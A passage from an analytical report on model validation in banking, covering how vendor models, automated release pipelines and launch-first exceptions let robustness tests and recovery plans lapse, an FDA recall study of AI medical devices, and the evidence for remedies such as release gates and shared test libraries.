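Models bought from outside suppliers also add to validators' workload. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts. A validator with five weeks and no access to the code may reasonably file the vendor's report and move on to a model whose code they can inspect. Outside systems made up 53% of the high-materiality systems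 in the survey, so this shortcut applies to many of the most important models.

### Where the release process loses the test

Many firms now release models through an automated pipeline, a series of programs that retrain a model, check it and put it into use. The pipeline runs only the checks that someone has written into it.

The engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described releasing models in stages. A team first scores a new version on held-out data. It may then run the version on live cases without letting it affect decisions, and afterwards give it a small share of real traffic. These stages catch crashes and sudden drops in accuracy. They don't naturally test what happens when, for example, payment records go missing, because the records are available on most days.

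A robustness test can be dropped when a model moves from a developer's notebook into the pipeline. At a bank, for example, someone might perturb the inputs by hand for the first release and paste a chart into the validation report. The pipeline then retrains the model every month and compares only its AUC with the previous version's. After a year, the bank has released twelve versions that nobody has tested for robustness to noise, but the approval still lists the test as complete. The interview studies make this account plausible, but they don't measure how common it is.

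Recovery is even easier to neglect, because the fallback usually isn't in the pipeline. When a new version of the card model adds an input, nothing prompts anyone to check whether the old scorecard still works without it. The split between model-risk and operational-resilience teams probably contributes, but the survey figures on exit plans and kill switches don't show whether it does, because they would be the same if one team owned both jobs and neglected recovery.

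### Permission to launch first

Some rules let a firm use a model before validators have finished. SR 26-2, for example, allows this for an urgent business need, and a business unit will sometimes choose to declare one rather than wait.

But the British examples suggest that firms usually skip robustness tests and recovery plans without formal permission. The PRA expects exceptions to be temporary and to have senior approval, yet firms in Britain still launched tools before arranging their governance. The comparison is loose because the FCA's examples cover many firms outside the PRA's model-risk rules. If 92% of banks really have a language model running outside formal governance, most of those models probably never had an exception because nobody had entered them in the inventory, so validators didn't know to ask for tests.

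To find out how its own models end up without full validation, a bank can list every model that went live in the past year and record whether each had a full validation, a documented exception, a low rating that excused it, or no entry at all. If more models had low ratings or no entry than had documented exceptions, tightening the rules on exceptions won't achieve much.

### Recalled medical devices

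The nearest thing to evidence that missing tests lead to failures comes from medicine. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly involved devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients.

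The study can't show that testing on patients would have prevented the recalls. Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. When few devices have clinical validation, most recalled devices will lack it too, whatever caused the recall. If 80% of all devices and 80% of recalled devices lacked validation, for instance, validated devices would have been recalled at the same rate as the others.

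Even a real gap in recall rates could have other causes. Publicly traded companies made a little over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be in more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault, and large companies may report faults sooner. Public companies may also face more pressure to launch early, which could cause both the missing validation and the faults.

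A recall can also follow a fault that no clinical test would look for, such as a software error that delays results. A device with no reported validation may have been validated in unpublished work. Researchers could better test whether missing validation leads to recalls by comparing devices of the same type, age and sales, and by counting only recalls for wrong outputs. Even then, the result would concern tests on patients, which differ from the noise and fault tests a bank might skip.

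### The case for skipping

Skipping a robustness test is sometimes sensible. Suppose a model decides who gets a payment reminder and sends 500 unnecessary letters a year at €1 each. A €20,000 test would take 40 years to pay for itself, even if it prevented every mistake. The FCA accepts this kind of reasoning. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that a firm whose AI has little autonomy and much human involvement may be able to treat the use as relatively low risk and some of the guidance as less relevant.

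The PRA also warns that small risks can add up. A bank that uses the same technique in 40 portfolios may rate each model as low risk, even though a weakness in the technique would affect all of them at once. With 40 reminder models, the unnecessary letters cost €20,000 a year. If a single test of the shared technique prevented most of these letters, it could pay for itself in little more than a year.

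A stronger defence of skipping the tests is that nobody has proved they prevent losses. Choosing models by their performance under noise helped in only some of the cancer-data experiments, and the Bank of England's Covid-19 survey couldn't show whether resilience testing had helped. A validator with six weeks may do more good by checking whether a variable leaks the outcome, a common fault that can make a model worthless, than by producing another robustness chart.

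This argument justifies choosing tests carefully but is less convincing as a reason to run none, since simple tests, such as blanking a field or raising every stated income by 25%, take an afternoon and can reveal thousands of wrong decisions. The PRA makes a related point when it recommends well-researched tests suited to the data over routine procedures.

Critics of the old American guidance also argue that documentation takes time away from analysis. If a validator has 30 working days and spends 18 of them writing and formatting, cutting the report by a third frees six days for testing. But nobody seems to have checked whether banks that write shorter reports do more testing. A bank could instead use the six days to validate another model.

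Skipping a test or recovery plan is easiest to defend when someone has recorded the decision. A line in the inventory such as "no noise test, because the model only orders reminder letters" takes a minute to write, and a later validator can see when the reason no longer applies. Supervisors describe omissions with wrong ratings and missing entries, which don't look like decisions of this kind.

### How well the remedies work

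A release gate is an automatic check that stops a new version from going live unless it passes. For the card model, a gate might run two tests on 6,000 saved applications. The first would add noise to the applications and block the release if more than 2% of decisions changed. The second would blank the payment records for a tenth of them and block the release if the system failed to raise an alarm. A gate addresses the pipeline problem because a test that is part of the code runs on every version, including rushed ones.

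The weakness of a strict gate is false alarms, which become more likely with every added check. If a gate often blocks good releases, engineers will ask for a way to bypass it, much as engineers at Meta silenced their data alerts. Strict gates therefore need few checks, with limits based on decisions that would cost money, and someone outside the development team has to approve every bypass.

There is little evidence that mandatory checks reduce failures. The closest case is European algorithmic trading, where firms must test before launch and validate every year. Reviews by ESMA and the FCA still found uneven controls, so requiring a check doesn't guarantee that firms do it well. The requirement may still have reduced failures, since nobody knows how the same firms would have behaved without it.

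Shared test libraries such as PiML reduce the work of testing. A validator who can run a noise test in ten lines of code has less reason to skip it, and using the same code makes results easier to compare. But PiML's creators haven't reported whether the institutions that adopted it test more models or have fewer failures. Libraries also spread their default settings. If every bank adds the same bell-shaped noise by default, every bank will miss other kinds of error, such as a bill recorded in the wrong currency.

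The best remedy for a shortage of validators is to let developers run the tests and have independent people review them, which the American agencies accepted in 2011. Developers can test early, when problems are easier to fix. But they might choose settings their model will pass, so validators should set the perturbation budget, the list of faults and the pass marks before anyone sees a result. Validators can then rerun a sample of the tests. If 20 of 200 reported results are wrong, rerunning 20 tests at random gives nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong result. This arrangement would save most of the validators' time, but no published comparison shows that it catches as many faults as full independent testing.

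The PRA suggests setting measurable triggers for revalidation and approving fallback models in advance, with kill switches for extreme cases. These suggestions are useful, but the PRA's slides go too far in attributing declining performance to poor testing during development. Better testing in 2019 would not have shown a bank how borrowers would behave during the payment holidays of 2020, so there is reason to have a fallback ready however good the tests were.

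A single bank would struggle to tell which remedy works. Suppose it introduced a release gate for 100 of its 200 models. If 5% of models normally fail in a year, it would expect five failures among the models without the gate and, if the gate halved the risk, two or three among those with it. Chance alone often produces a difference that small. Regulators could collect enough cases by pooling reports from many firms. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If the reports also recorded which tests the model had passed and whether a fallback took over, regulators could begin to learn which omissions matter.
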